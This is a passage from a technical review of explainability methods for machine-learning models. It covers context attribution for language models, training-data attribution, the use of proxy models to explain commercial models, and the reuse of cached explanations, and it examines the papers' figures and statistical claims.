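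The search assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The two had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA, but some paragraphs may still be exceptions. The search can also miss sentences whose effects cancel. If one sentence raises the log-probability of the response by 3 and another in the same paragraph lowers it by 3, the paragraph may score 0 and the search will discard both. Shortening the document can change the scores of the remaining sentences. A sentence that repeats a fact from a discarded paragraph had little effect in the full document, but it may now be the only source of that fact.

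The third shortcut is to calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. The large model still generates the response, and the small one only estimates how probable that response is with and without each passage. A more careful version uses the small model to choose the most promising sentences, then scores those with the large one.

| Shortcut | Speedup | Agreement with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model |
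|---|---|---|
| Reuse of keys and values | 2 in theory, 1.6 measured | Exact apart from rounding |
| Paragraphs first, then sentences | 3.75 in the example above | Correlation of 0.97 between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores |
| Stand-in with 8 billion parameters | About 9 in theory | Correlation of 0.94 |
| Stand-in with 1 billion parameters | About 70 in theory | Correlation of 0.88 |
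| 8-billion stand-in picks ten sentences for the large model to score | About 6 in theory for 41 sentences | The ten include 85% of the sentences with unusually high exact scores |

Together, the shortcuts can be more than 300 times faster than the exact calculation, and scoring a response then takes about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. The correlations may overstate the agreement on ordinary sentences. Most sentences in these contexts score near zero and a few score very high, and those few can produce a high correlation even if the order of the rest is mostly noise.

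Liu, Kandpal and Raffel therefore judge the final rankings by whether the sentences with unusually high exact scores come first. If there are two such sentences and a fast method ranks them first and fourth, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. By this measure, AttriBoT was the most accurate method at almost every speed they tried. However, simply adding up the model's attention to each sentence did surprisingly well when the target was a Qwen model. ContextCite needed far more computation to match AttriBoT, but the test favours AttriBoT because the exact scores are leave-one-out values, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate.

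They also compared the rankings with sentences that people had marked as important. At a speedup of 300, average precision fell by 10%, less than it fell in the comparison with the large model's own scores. Measuring fidelity against human judgements would therefore have overstated how faithful the shortcuts were.

### Estimating every value from a limited number of runs

AttriBoT has no guarantee about the size of its errors. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method that has one if the model meets a condition called stability.

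The method starts by making removal gradual. Each token gets a removal weight w between 0 (keep it) and 1 (remove it). Language models combine information from different tokens through attention, which is a weighted average, and the removal weights reduce each token's share of it:

$$\text{output} = \frac{\sum_j (1-w_j)\,e^{a_j}\,u_j}{\sum_j (1-w_j)\,e^{a_j}}$$

Here uⱼ is the information from token j, and aⱼ determines how much attention the token gets. At w = 1, the token has no effect on the others, as if it were deleted but the rest kept their original positions.

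The log-probability of the response is now a smooth function of the removal weights, so its slope at w = 0 gives a first estimate of the effect of removing a token completely. One backpropagation pass computes this slope for every token. But the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a token has 90% of the attention in a single step and carries the value 1, while everything else carries 0. Removing the token lowers the output from 0.9 to 0, but the estimated drop is only 0.09, because the token keeps most of the attention until its removal weight is almost 1.

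Higher-order terms correct the estimate. In this example the exact fall is

$$0.09w + 0.081w^2 + 0.0729w^3 + \dots$$

At w = 1, the first four terms add up to only 0.31. If the token had 20% of the attention, the series would be 0.16w + 0.032w² + 0.0064w³ and so on. Its first four terms would then add up to 0.1997, and the true value would be 0.2.

Stability means that the terms shrink fast enough. If ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the combined size of all terms of order r, the guarantee requires that

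$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha}{4^r}$$

for some constant α. The token with 20% of the attention meets this condition in the one-step example, but the one with 90% doesn't.

There are far too many higher-order terms to compute them all. A context of 1,000 tokens has a million of the second order and a billion of the third. Most describe joint effects of different tokens, while a leave-one-out value needs only the terms that involve one token by itself. Liaw and colleagues isolate these with random numbers, a technique called sketching:

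1. Give every token a random number.
2. Compute how the gradient changes when the removal weights move in the direction of these numbers. For each token, this gives the sum of its second-order terms, each multiplied by the other token's random number. The same run gives the higher orders.
3. Multiply each token's sum by its own random number.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, discard the most extreme results and average the rest.
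5. Calculate the exact values for the tokens with the noisiest estimates.

With two tokens and random signs g₁ and g₂, each 1 or −1, the second step gives T₁₁g₁ + T₁₂g₂ for the first token. Multiplying by g₁ gives T₁₁ + T₁₂g₁g₂. Since g₁g₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the joint effect T₁₂ averages out, leaving T₁₁, the term we need. Liaw and colleagues use complex random numbers, which extend this cancellation to higher orders.

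To estimate every leave-one-out value with an error of at most about ε, the number of evaluations has the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

whatever the length of the context, as long as α doesn't grow with it. By this formula, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations. An earlier technique, adapted to the same problem, needs a number of the order of log(n)/ε², which grows with the context.

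The formula leaves out a constant factor, which is large in the proof. For ε = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the proof uses more than 13,000 evaluations, so for any shorter context the method calculates every value exactly. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it includes gradients and higher-order terms. Constants in proofs are often much larger than a method needs in practice, but experiments are needed to measure the difference.

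Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method that can only request scores, gradients and their rates of change can beat this formula by more than a constant factor. They consider functions with only second-order terms and random coefficients. Each request reveals a few combinations of the coefficients. After too few requests, at least half of the values that a leave-one-out method needs are still partly random, and with so many uncertain values, at least one estimate is likely to be badly wrong. The proof doesn't rule out faster methods that use the internal structure of a language model.

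In a small experiment, they gave 12 short paragraphs to Llama-3.2-1B and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh paragraph contained the answer. They calculated that paragraph's effect exactly, estimated the effects of the other 11 using eight sets of random numbers, and repeated this 128 times. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they estimated, as stability requires, and the estimates varied less than those of the earlier technique.

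The paper calls the experiment a minimal proof of concept and notes that calculating all 12 values exactly may be faster. The seventh paragraph also stayed in place during the measurement of how fast the terms shrank, so the experiment didn't test stability where it is most doubtful. A passage that dominates the response resembles the token with 90% of the attention, so it is the most likely to violate the condition. Calculating the values of such passages exactly is sensible if there are only a few and the gradient can identify them.

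### When the model already knew the answer

A relevant passage can have a leave-one-out value near zero, even when the value is computed exactly. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual which states that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, it gives the same answer without the manual, so the supporting passage gets a score close to zero.

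Trinh and colleagues tested ContextCite, AttriBoT and two other methods, and called their attributions unfaithful when the model already has the knowledge. That criticism is too strong if the score is meant to measure only the effect of removing the text, because the response doesn't depend on the passage and a score near zero is correct. The score is misleading if someone reads it as a measure of whether the passage supports the answer, and a system that discarded low-scoring passages could lose the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

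One proposal is to measure whether the model still answers correctly, rather than how probable its original response is. If accuracy is 80% with the full context, 50% without the top-ranked passages and 40% with no context, those passages account for (80 − 50)/(80 − 40), or three quarters, of what the context contributed. Finding where the model learned what it knew without the context is beyond this measure and requires tracing the response to the training data.

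### Retraining without one example

The exact way to measure a training example's effect on a model's output is to remove the example, retrain the model and measure how the output changes. Doing this for each of a million examples means training a million more models. Faster methods estimate this change from gradients, which show how each example altered the model during training and how those changes affect the output.

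Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) released the software library *dattri-LLM* in September and compared several such estimates with actual retraining. They further trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 512 sequences of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles. They then repeated this training 50 times, each time without one randomly chosen sequence, and measured how the loss changed on 64 other sequences. Loss is the average negative log-probability of a text's tokens, so this is again a change in the probability of a fixed text.

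The rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects of the 50 removals was calculated for each of the 64 sequences, then averaged. The same was done with two larger models. Times are for attributing all 64 sequences on one high-end graphics processor.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
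| AdamW-influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW-influence, 512 entries per layer | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |

AdamW-influence tracks each training example's effect through all later training steps. Versions that need fewer computing resources keep only a random selection of the gradient's entries and average the scores from ten such selections. MAGIC computes the gradient of the final loss through the whole training run. EK-FAC uses only the trained model and does not account for the order of the training examples.

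On GPT-2, the faster version with 8,192 entries takes about a fortieth as long as the full version, and its correlation is 0.083 lower. Only the faster versions are available for the larger models, and the best correlation on OLMo-3-7B is 0.633. A ranking with that correlation can help to find groups of influential examples but isn't reliable enough to identify the single most influential one.

The experimental setup also favoured gradient methods. Training lasted only 16 steps with a low learning rate, so removing one sequence changed the model very little, and gradients predict small changes best. The correlation could be lower after a long training run. The reported times leave out the retraining, so they don't show how much time the estimates saved. Retraining with each of the 512 sequences left out in turn would have meant 512 runs of 16 steps, which may not have taken much longer than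 the most accurate estimate, at 19 minutes. Repeated retraining isn't a practical alternative for a model that takes weeks to train.

Each retraining run started from the same model and used the other sequences in the same order. This isolates the effect of the missing sequence, but only for that order. A sequence near the end of training may have a larger effect than it would have had at the start. Measuring how much a sequence matters in general, for instance to decide how much to pay its owner, would require averaging over many training orders.

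## Explaining one language model with another

Measuring what a language model's response depends on can take hundreds of runs, and many of the faster methods need the model's gradients. People who use a commercial model over the internet pay for every run and can't access its gradients. One way to avoid both problems is to explain a proxy model instead, which is cheaper or more accessible than the target model that produced the response.

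If LIME runs the model on 1,000 altered versions of each input, explaining 50 inputs takes 50,000 runs. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at more than $100 for GPT-4o. Paying for these runs doesn't give access to the model's internals, because companies usually reveal at most the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens.

Unlike LIME's surrogates, a proxy is not fitted to the target model. AttriBoT's proxy is a smaller model from the target's own family, but a proxy can also come from a different company.

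The approach assumes that models that give the same answers do so for the same reasons, but a lending model that uses only income can make the same decisions as one that uses only postcode.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often models that give the same answer differ in their reasons. The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared their Shapley values on inputs where all five gave the same answer. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Some of the disagreement comes from pairing different types of model, but the rate was still 34.4% in a separate comparison between neural networks. Language models might have more similar reasons because they learn from much of the same text.

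### Agreement on answers, reasons and internals

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this in June on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt, they recorded the log-odds of "true", ℓ, and the leave-one-out value of each sentence, Δℓ. They then compared a proxy S with a target T by the squared correlation, r², between the two models' numbers:

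$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

F_pred measures agreement on predictions, and F_attr measures agreement on attributions. An r² of 1 means that one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's. Like other correlations, r² doesn't test whether a proxy's attributions have the right size.

For the models with open weights, Chlenski and colleagues also compared internals. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

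| What they compared | Median r² |
|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 |
| Effects of removing a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effects of removing a word | 0.168 |
| Attention to each sentence (open models) | 0.904 |
| How far a removal moves the internal state (open models) | 0.843 |
| Which way it moves relative to the answer (open models) | 0.201 |
| Attention in an open model against effects of removal in another model | 0.002 |

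For a typical pair, then, the proxy's sentence attributions leave 55% of the variance in the target's attributions unexplained. Random variation between runs accounts for little of this. When Chlenski and colleagues reran the models, the results were consistent enough that every pair could have reached an r² of at least 0.913.

Some of the agreement has little to do with the passage. For example, removing the question pushes both models away from whatever answer they gave. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the two models had given the same combination of answers. The shuffled attributions still had an r² of 0.175 with the other model's. For passage sentences alone, the shuffled value was 0.017 and the real one was 0.404, so the models do share some of their reasons.

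### Why predictions seem to agree more

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 suggests that models often give the same answer for different reasons. However, much of the agreement on predictions is just agreement about which statements are true.

Suppose two models always answer correctly. Each assigns log-odds of 5 or 7 to true statements and −5 or −7 to false ones, but their choices between 5 and 7 are unrelated. The r² between their log-odds is 0.95 over all the statements but 0 among the true statements alone, because the overall correlation comes from the models agreeing on which statements are true. A leave-one-out value is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so most of the effect of this agreement cancels out of the attributions.

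Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within each correct answer.

| Prompts | Predictions | Sentence attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Most of the gap disappears in the second and third rows, and it reverses in the last two. The reversal is partly due to keeping only correct answers, which leaves less variation in the log-odds for the other model to match. Still, the table doesn't support a general rule that models agree more on answers than on reasons.

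Agreement on predictions is useful for choosing a proxy. It ranked the 55 pairs of models almost the same way as agreement on attributions did (rank correlation 0.94). But it doesn't show how good the chosen proxy's explanations will be.

All eleven models came out in 2024 or 2025, so they are well behind current ones. The test also takes each answer from the model's first token, while many newer models reason at length before they answer. The test could not include the Claude and GPT-5 families because their log-probabilities are not available.

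### Why attention is a poor guide

Attention was very similar across open models in *Surrogate Fidelity*, but it predicted almost nothing about the effects of removals. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 16 models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.77 for attention but only 0.48 to 0.63 for three gradient-based estimates of each token's influence.

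One reason is that attention is never negative, so two models can pay equal attention to a sentence that one treats as evidence for "true" and the other as evidence for "false". This is only part of the explanation, because even when Chlenski and colleagues ignored the direction of the effects, attention explained only 20% of the variation in their size, and 14% for passage sentences.

The geometry of the model's final step shows how similar internals can produce different effects. Let z be the internal state just before the answer, v the direction in that space that raises the log-odds of "true", and Δz the original state minus the state after a removal. The effect of the removal is

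$$\Delta\ell = \|\Delta z\|\,\|v\|\,\cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Suppose v has length 1 and removing a sentence moves each model's state by 10. If the cosine between that shift and v is 0.1 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the effects are 1 and −1. Most of the measured cosines were close to zero, so a small difference in angle can reverse the sign of an effect.

The median r² of 0.843 for the size of the movement also overstates how similar the models are, because removing an instruction moves every model's state a long way, whatever the passage. For passage sentences alone, the figure was 0.599.

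### When a proxy finds the right sentence

Fidelity varies widely between prompts, which an average doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues looked for prompts where Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, could explain GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by support, which is how much Qwen's log-odds for its own answer fall when the sentence that most supports that answer is removed from the passage. An auditor can calculate support without running GPT-4o.

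In the third of prompts with the highest support, the same passage sentence had the most influence on both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the rest. In that top third, picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question matched GPT-4o 63% of the time, and a random pick would match 29% of the time. Ranking prompts by support also worked for five other target models. Ranking them by Qwen's confidence didn't help, probably because a model can be confident without relying on any single sentence.

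Qwen answered "true" to most of the high-support prompts. A passage usually states a true fact in one sentence, but a "false" answer often depends on what the passage leaves out, and removing text cannot reveal that.

A proxy is also a poor tool for investigating errors it doesn't share, which may be where an auditor needs it most. When a target gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, they had the same top sentence only 40–49% of the time, even on high-support prompts. When they made the same mistake, the rate was 66–80%.

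### Screening a proxy before using it

Liu, Yu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in a paper at ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing. They used cheap models to explain expensive ones with LIME and KernelSHAP, and reported that the explanations had over 90% of the fidelity of those made with the expensive models themselves, at 9.5% of the cost.

An explanation's fidelity, q(x), measures how often it predicts the target model's answer across altered versions of the input x. A proxy explanation is fitted to the proxy model's answers but tested on the target model's.

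They screen every proxy in two stages. The first happens once per task, on inputs for which the proxy and the target give the same answer. For each input, they compute

$$d_i = q_{\text{proxy}}(x_i) - 0.9\,q_{\text{direct}}(x_i)$$

where q_direct is the fidelity of an explanation fitted to the target itself. They add inputs one at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the average of d lies entirely above or below zero. The proxy passes if the interval is above zero, and fails if it is below zero or if 50 inputs aren't enough to decide.

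Suppose direct explanations have an average fidelity of 0.90 and proxy explanations 0.88. The average of d is then 0.88 − 0.81 = 0.07. If d has a standard deviation of 0.2, the proxy needs about 34 inputs to pass.

In the second stage, the system compares the two models' answers on each new input. If they match, the user receives the proxy's explanation. If they don't, the system explains the target directly at full cost.

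Checking the interval after every input gives a bad proxy many chances to pass by luck, so the true confidence level is below 95%. In practice this seems to have mattered little, since on average 98.9% of the proxies that passed did reach the threshold.

The 9.5% figure is for GPT-4o, and it treats running the proxy on one's own computer as free. For proxies that charge by use, the published cost ratios average about 12.6%. The saving also varies by task, and on multiple-choice exam questions the cost was about 18% even with free proxies. The 2025 preprint by Liu, Yu and colleagues gave an overall figure of 11%, at a stricter confidence level of 99%.

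### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Suppose the target's log-odds of "yes" are 3a + b + c − 0.5 and the proxy's are a + b + 3c − 0.5, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if removed. Both models answer "yes" unless all three features are missing, so they agree on all eight versions of the input. An exact explanation of the proxy therefore predicts every answer the target gives and has 100% fidelity, even though the target gives the most weight to a and the proxy gives the most weight to c.

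But the leave-one-out values are (3, 1, 1) for the target and (1, 1, 3) for the proxy. The proxy's explanation shows the wrong feature as most important, and the correlation between the two lists is −0.5. An explanation that always predicted "yes" would also have high fidelity, at 87.5%, just short of the 90% threshold.

The threshold is also relative to the fidelity of the direct explanations. On high-school chemistry questions, LIME's direct explanations of GPT-4o had a fidelity of only 80.4%, so a proxy could pass with about 72%.

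Screening questions by how the models answered them accounts for another part of the difference. In chemistry, explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B predicted 58.6% of GPT-4o's answers across all questions, and 73.4% when the two models agreed. Chlenski and colleagues kept every prompt in their main results. When they kept only the prompts that both models answered correctly, the median r² for attributions rose from 0.451 to 0.586.

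The choice of pairs also matters. Liu, Yu and colleagues calculated the 9.5% from the cheapest proxies that passed the screening, while the 0.451 is a median over all pairs. But even the best pair of an open and a closed model in *Surrogate Fidelity* had an r² of only 0.555, so choosing better pairs would not remove the disagreement.

Finally, the tasks differed. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested models on exam questions, short factual answers and the sentiment of single sentences, while BoolQ requires a model to find evidence in a passage. Qwen 2.5-0.5B was the cheapest suitable proxy for explaining GPT-4o with LIME on the short factual answers, but in *Surrogate Fidelity* it agreed poorly with every other model. A proxy that passes on one task and measure may therefore fail on another.

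Practical tests have had mixed results. Liu, Yu and colleagues used explanations to decide which worked examples to delete from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance.

| Method | Average share of examples deleted |
|---|---|
| Random deletion | 45.9% |
| Proxy explanations | 55.4% |
| Direct explanations | 60.5% |

The proxy explanations achieved over 90% of the compression of the direct ones, but random deletion achieved 76%. The proxies therefore provided about two thirds of the direct explanations' improvement over random deletion.

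Proxy explanations did better at finding harmful examples that the researchers had planted in the prompt. On a sentiment task, removing the examples with negative attributions gave an accuracy of 94.0% with proxy explanations and 94.2% with direct ones, compared with 87.1% when examples were removed at random. Finding harmful examples requires only the sign of each attribution, which may be easier for a proxy to get right than the exact order.

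### Does a closer match make a better proxy?

If similar models produce their outputs for similar reasons, a proxy that resembles the target more closely should explain it better. Research on written explanations partly supports this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe a target model's internal workings. A copy of the target did this better than other models, including more capable ones, and performance rose with the explainer's similarity to the target.

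*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced a model's explanation of its answer with explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other models were stronger. This is further evidence that different models can give the same answer for different reasons.

However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict themselves and each other, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both were trained on the same data about the target model, so an outside model may be able to make up for its lack of inside knowledge if it sees enough of the target's behaviour.

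*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a small open model as a proxy for an agent, a language model that takes actions such as cancelling a booking. An auditor asks about one action, for example where the booking number came from. The proxy then ranks the earlier steps by combining their relevance to the question with gradients that measure how strongly each step affects the proxy's preference for that action.

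In an experiment published in September, researchers measured how often each of several proxy models would have taken the same action as the agent, Qwen3.5-9B, and how highly each proxy ranked the correct source. Proxies that imitated the agent more closely didn't reliably rank the correct source higher. Two Granite models imitated the agent much less closely than Qwen3.5-9B did when it served as its own proxy, but they ranked the correct source higher.

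The study took its correct sources from annotations that an AI model drafted and people checked. These annotations record where information first appeared in the visible history, and Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues distinguish this from what caused the action inside the agent. A proxy can therefore find the documented source without being faithful to the agent, so this result need not contradict the idea that a proxy should resemble its target.

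One of the errors in the study shows how the two standards can conflict. A customer-service agent looked up a ZIP code at step 12, used it to update an order at step 17, and later used it to change the customer's address. The annotation gives step 12 as the source of the ZIP code in the address change, so the system's answer of step 17 counts as an error. But the agent may have copied the code from step 17, in which case the system's answer would be faithful. Testing this would require removing the code from each step separately, then from both, and rerunning the agent each time.

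## Reusing a stored explanation for a similar input

Besides using a proxy model to produce each explanation with less computation, a system can store earlier explanations in a cache and reuse them for similar inputs. If a camera on a production line records the same kind of scratch hundreds of times a day, the system can compute one explanation and return it each time.

*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* describes a lookup procedure based on its four conditions for reuse:

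1. Convert the new input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs close together, and find the nearest stored inputs.
2. Skip any that are further away than a set distance.
3. Skip any for which the model made a different prediction.
4. If the model has changed since the cache stored an explanation, test the explanation and skip it if it fails.
5. Return the first remaining explanation whose recorded fidelity is high enough. If none remains, compute a fresh one.

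The small model f = 2a + b + ac shows why similar inputs and equal predictions are not enough to justify reusing an explanation. In the earlier example, it approves both the stored case, a = b = c = 1, and a new one with c = 0. Fresh Shapley values for the new case, (2, 1, 0), predict the effect of every removal exactly, because without c the model is 2a + b. The stored values, (2.5, 1, 0.5), overstate the effects of removing a and c by 0.5 each.

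| Features removed | Actual drop | Fresh forecast | Stored forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a, b | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| a, c | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The stored values have a mean squared error of 0.429, three times the 0.143 they had for the original input.

Comparing the scores instead of the decisions would catch this mistake, since the new score is 3 and the old one was 4. But it would miss the error in a case with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, which also scores 4. The stored values add up to the right total for that case, but their mean squared error is again 0.429.

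Part of the error comes from reusing the contributions as fixed numbers. If we instead use 2.5, 1 and 0.5 as weights and multiply them by the new values of a, b and c, then c gets no credit when it is 0. When a = b = 1, this reduces the mean squared error from 0.429 to 0.143. The remaining error comes from the weight of a, which still includes half of the joint effect of a and c.

The fidelity check in the last step doesn't solve the problem. The paper's conditions require a stored explanation to be faithful for the new input, but its lookup algorithm uses the fidelity recorded with the stored explanation and tests the explanation on the new input only if the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the cache would return the explanation that credits c, although c is absent.

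### How much explanations differ between similar inputs

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures how much a small change to one feature affects an explanation. Patel trained a random forest on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then kept the model fixed, grouped ages into three, five or ten bins, and replaced each age with its bin's midpoint. For SHAP, this is the same as explaining the original model for a person of the rounded age, with the ages in the reference data rounded too. The experiment therefore resembles a cache that reuses one person's explanation for someone who differs only in age.

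Similar inputs can get the same prediction but different attributions. Rounding changed the predicted class for only 0.8–5.8% of the 120 people tested. But for 45–94%, depending on the bins, the class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the differences between repeated runs.

Many of these changes were small, because SHAP's results varied very little between runs. The median change in the SHAP value for age ranged from 0.0009 to 0.0215 in probability. The top three features typically stayed the same, and the median rank correlation was at least 0.979. A refusal letter based on a reused explanation would usually list the same three reasons, but a statement of how much age contributed would be less accurate.

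Much larger differences are possible. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and Abid (2017) constructed pairs of images that looked the same to people and received the same label but had very different explanations. They searched for these pairs deliberately, so the explanations for ordinary pairs of similar images are unlikely to differ as much.

Other results suggest that many explanations are redundant. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) generated hundreds of local surrogates for each of twelve datasets and kept a few. It then explained each new input with the surrogate assigned to the nearest training example. In many tests, about five surrogates were as faithful on new inputs as a full set of 500.

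However, the full set also consisted of stored explanations, so the comparison shows that a few stored explanations can work as well as many, but not that they work as well as fresh ones. On the census data, a single linear model for the whole dataset had a lower average error on new inputs than the full set of local surrogates, although it was accurate enough for only about 60% of the people.

Seppäläinen and colleagues also use a measure, called instability, that suits a cache well. It applies each surrogate gᵢ to the κ nearest neighbours of the input it explains and averages the errors:

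$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{n\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{j\in \text{NN}_\kappa(i)} \ell\bigl(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\bigr)$$

Here n is the number of inputs and ℓ is the error, such as the squared difference. In the small model, the surrogate 2.5a + b + 0.5c has no error at its own input but predicts 3.5 instead of 3 when c = 0, a squared error of 0.25. The operator of a cache could calculate instability in advance to estimate how much reuse would reduce fidelity.

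### Choosing how similar is similar enough

Caches that store chatbots' answers have a similar problem, and researchers have studied it in more detail. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily. A single cutoff therefore either accepts too many incorrect matches or rejects most of the correct ones.

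Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested fixed similarity cutoffs on five streams of queries, with three different limits on the share of queries that receive a wrong answer. Even with a cutoff of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, the error rate exceeded the limit in five of the 15 tests. In the worst case, it was 5.2 times the limit.

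Their own cache stayed within the limit in all 15 tests, partly because it checks itself with random audits. Among the queries it could answer from the store, it sends a random share φ to the language model anyway. If A of the stored answers in this sample turn out to be wrong, then

$$\text{estimated wrong answers served} = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,A$$

If a cache audits 5% of its answers and finds two wrong, it has served an estimated 38 other wrong answers. This estimate is right on average even if the kinds of query change over time. An explanation cache could run similar audits by testing a random sample of stored explanations on new inputs before reusing them for those inputs.

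### Explainability-as-a-Service

*Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, published in February 2026, tested its cache in factory inspection with 150 devices, a fleet of 80 vehicles, and the monitoring of 200 patients. The cache served 72% of requests. The average response took 42 milliseconds, compared with 68 for the fastest alternative, which computed every explanation on nearby servers.

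The paper defines fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the model's output and the explanation's prediction. XaaS had a mean fidelity of 0.923, compared with 0.945 for a system that generated every explanation in the cloud and 0.941 for one that did so on each device.

These averages hide part of the loss because they include the 28% of requests for which XaaS computed a fresh explanation. If those explanations had a fidelity of 0.945, the average for the reused ones was

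$$\frac{0.923 - 0.28\times 0.945}{0.72} \approx 0.914$$

The loss per reused explanation would then be 0.031, rather than the 0.022 obtained from the overall means. The same calculation gives a different loss in each setting.

| Setting | Requests served from the cache | Mean fidelity | Implied fidelity of reused explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory inspection | 74.2% | 0.928 | 0.922 |
| Vehicles | 68.5% | 0.915 | 0.901 |
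| Patient monitoring | 73.8% | 0.926 | 0.919 |

Driving scenes vary more than factory images, so the nearest stored scene is probably a worse match. That would explain why the vehicles had the fewest matches and the largest implied loss.

This calculation is in doubt because the paper also reports that XaaS had a fidelity of only 0.918 with the cache off, when it computed every explanation afresh. That is lower than with the cache on. One possible reason is that XaaS chooses its explanation methods partly for speed, so its fresh explanations may be less faithful than those of the other systems. If its fresh explanations also had a fidelity of 0.918 with the cache on, the reused ones averaged 0.925, and reuse did not reduce fidelity. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the lower fidelity came from reusing explanations or from using faster methods.

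The paper also describes XaaS as statistically equivalent in fidelity to the cloud and on-device systems. But the 95% confidence interval for XaaS runs from 0.915 to 0.931, which excludes the other two systems' scores of 0.941 and 0.945. The difference may be too small to matter in practice, but to establish that, the researchers would have to choose the largest acceptable difference and show that the real one is smaller.

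### What 15 perturbations can detect

When the model has changed, XaaS tests a stored explanation by comparing its predictions with the model's output on 15 perturbations of the new input. The paper reports that this catches 95.5% of invalid explanations with 3.2% of the computation needed for a new one. It describes the 3.2% as a share of perturbations, but it also reports that a full SHAP explanation uses more than 1,000, and 15 is less than 1.5% of that. The 3.2% may include other computation.

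Without this test, mean fidelity fell to 0.887. The test runs only after a model is retrained, which happened about every six hours, so the drop reflects outdated explanations rather than poor matches between inputs.

Fifteen perturbations give a rough estimate if each one counts only as an agreement or a disagreement. For an explanation that agrees with the model 92% of the time, the standard error is

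$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{15}} \approx 0.07$$

A pass mark of 0.92 requires at least 14 agreements out of 15. An explanation that agrees 92% of the time would pass only 66% of the time, while one that agrees 80% of the time would still pass 17% of the time.

The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 2.8%. With agreements scored this way, valid explanations would need to agree with the model about 98% of the time for so few of them to fail the test. For the test to catch 95.5% of invalid explanations, they would need to agree with the model about 71% of the time or less. The test could therefore perform as reported if most explanations were either very good or clearly bad, but it would often misclassify those in between.

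Measuring the size of each error could make the test much more precise. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error would be 0.013, small enough to distinguish a fidelity of 0.92 from one of 0.887. The paper defines fidelity using the size of the errors, but describes the test only as comparing the outputs.

Running the test on every stored explanation, even when the model hasn't changed, would add little computation. If a fresh explanation takes 1,000 runs of the model and the cache serves 72% of requests, the average is 280 runs per request. Testing each reused explanation would raise this to about 291 if they all passed. Any that failed would need replacing, but the cache shouldn't return those anyway.

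### Certifying where an explanation stays faithful

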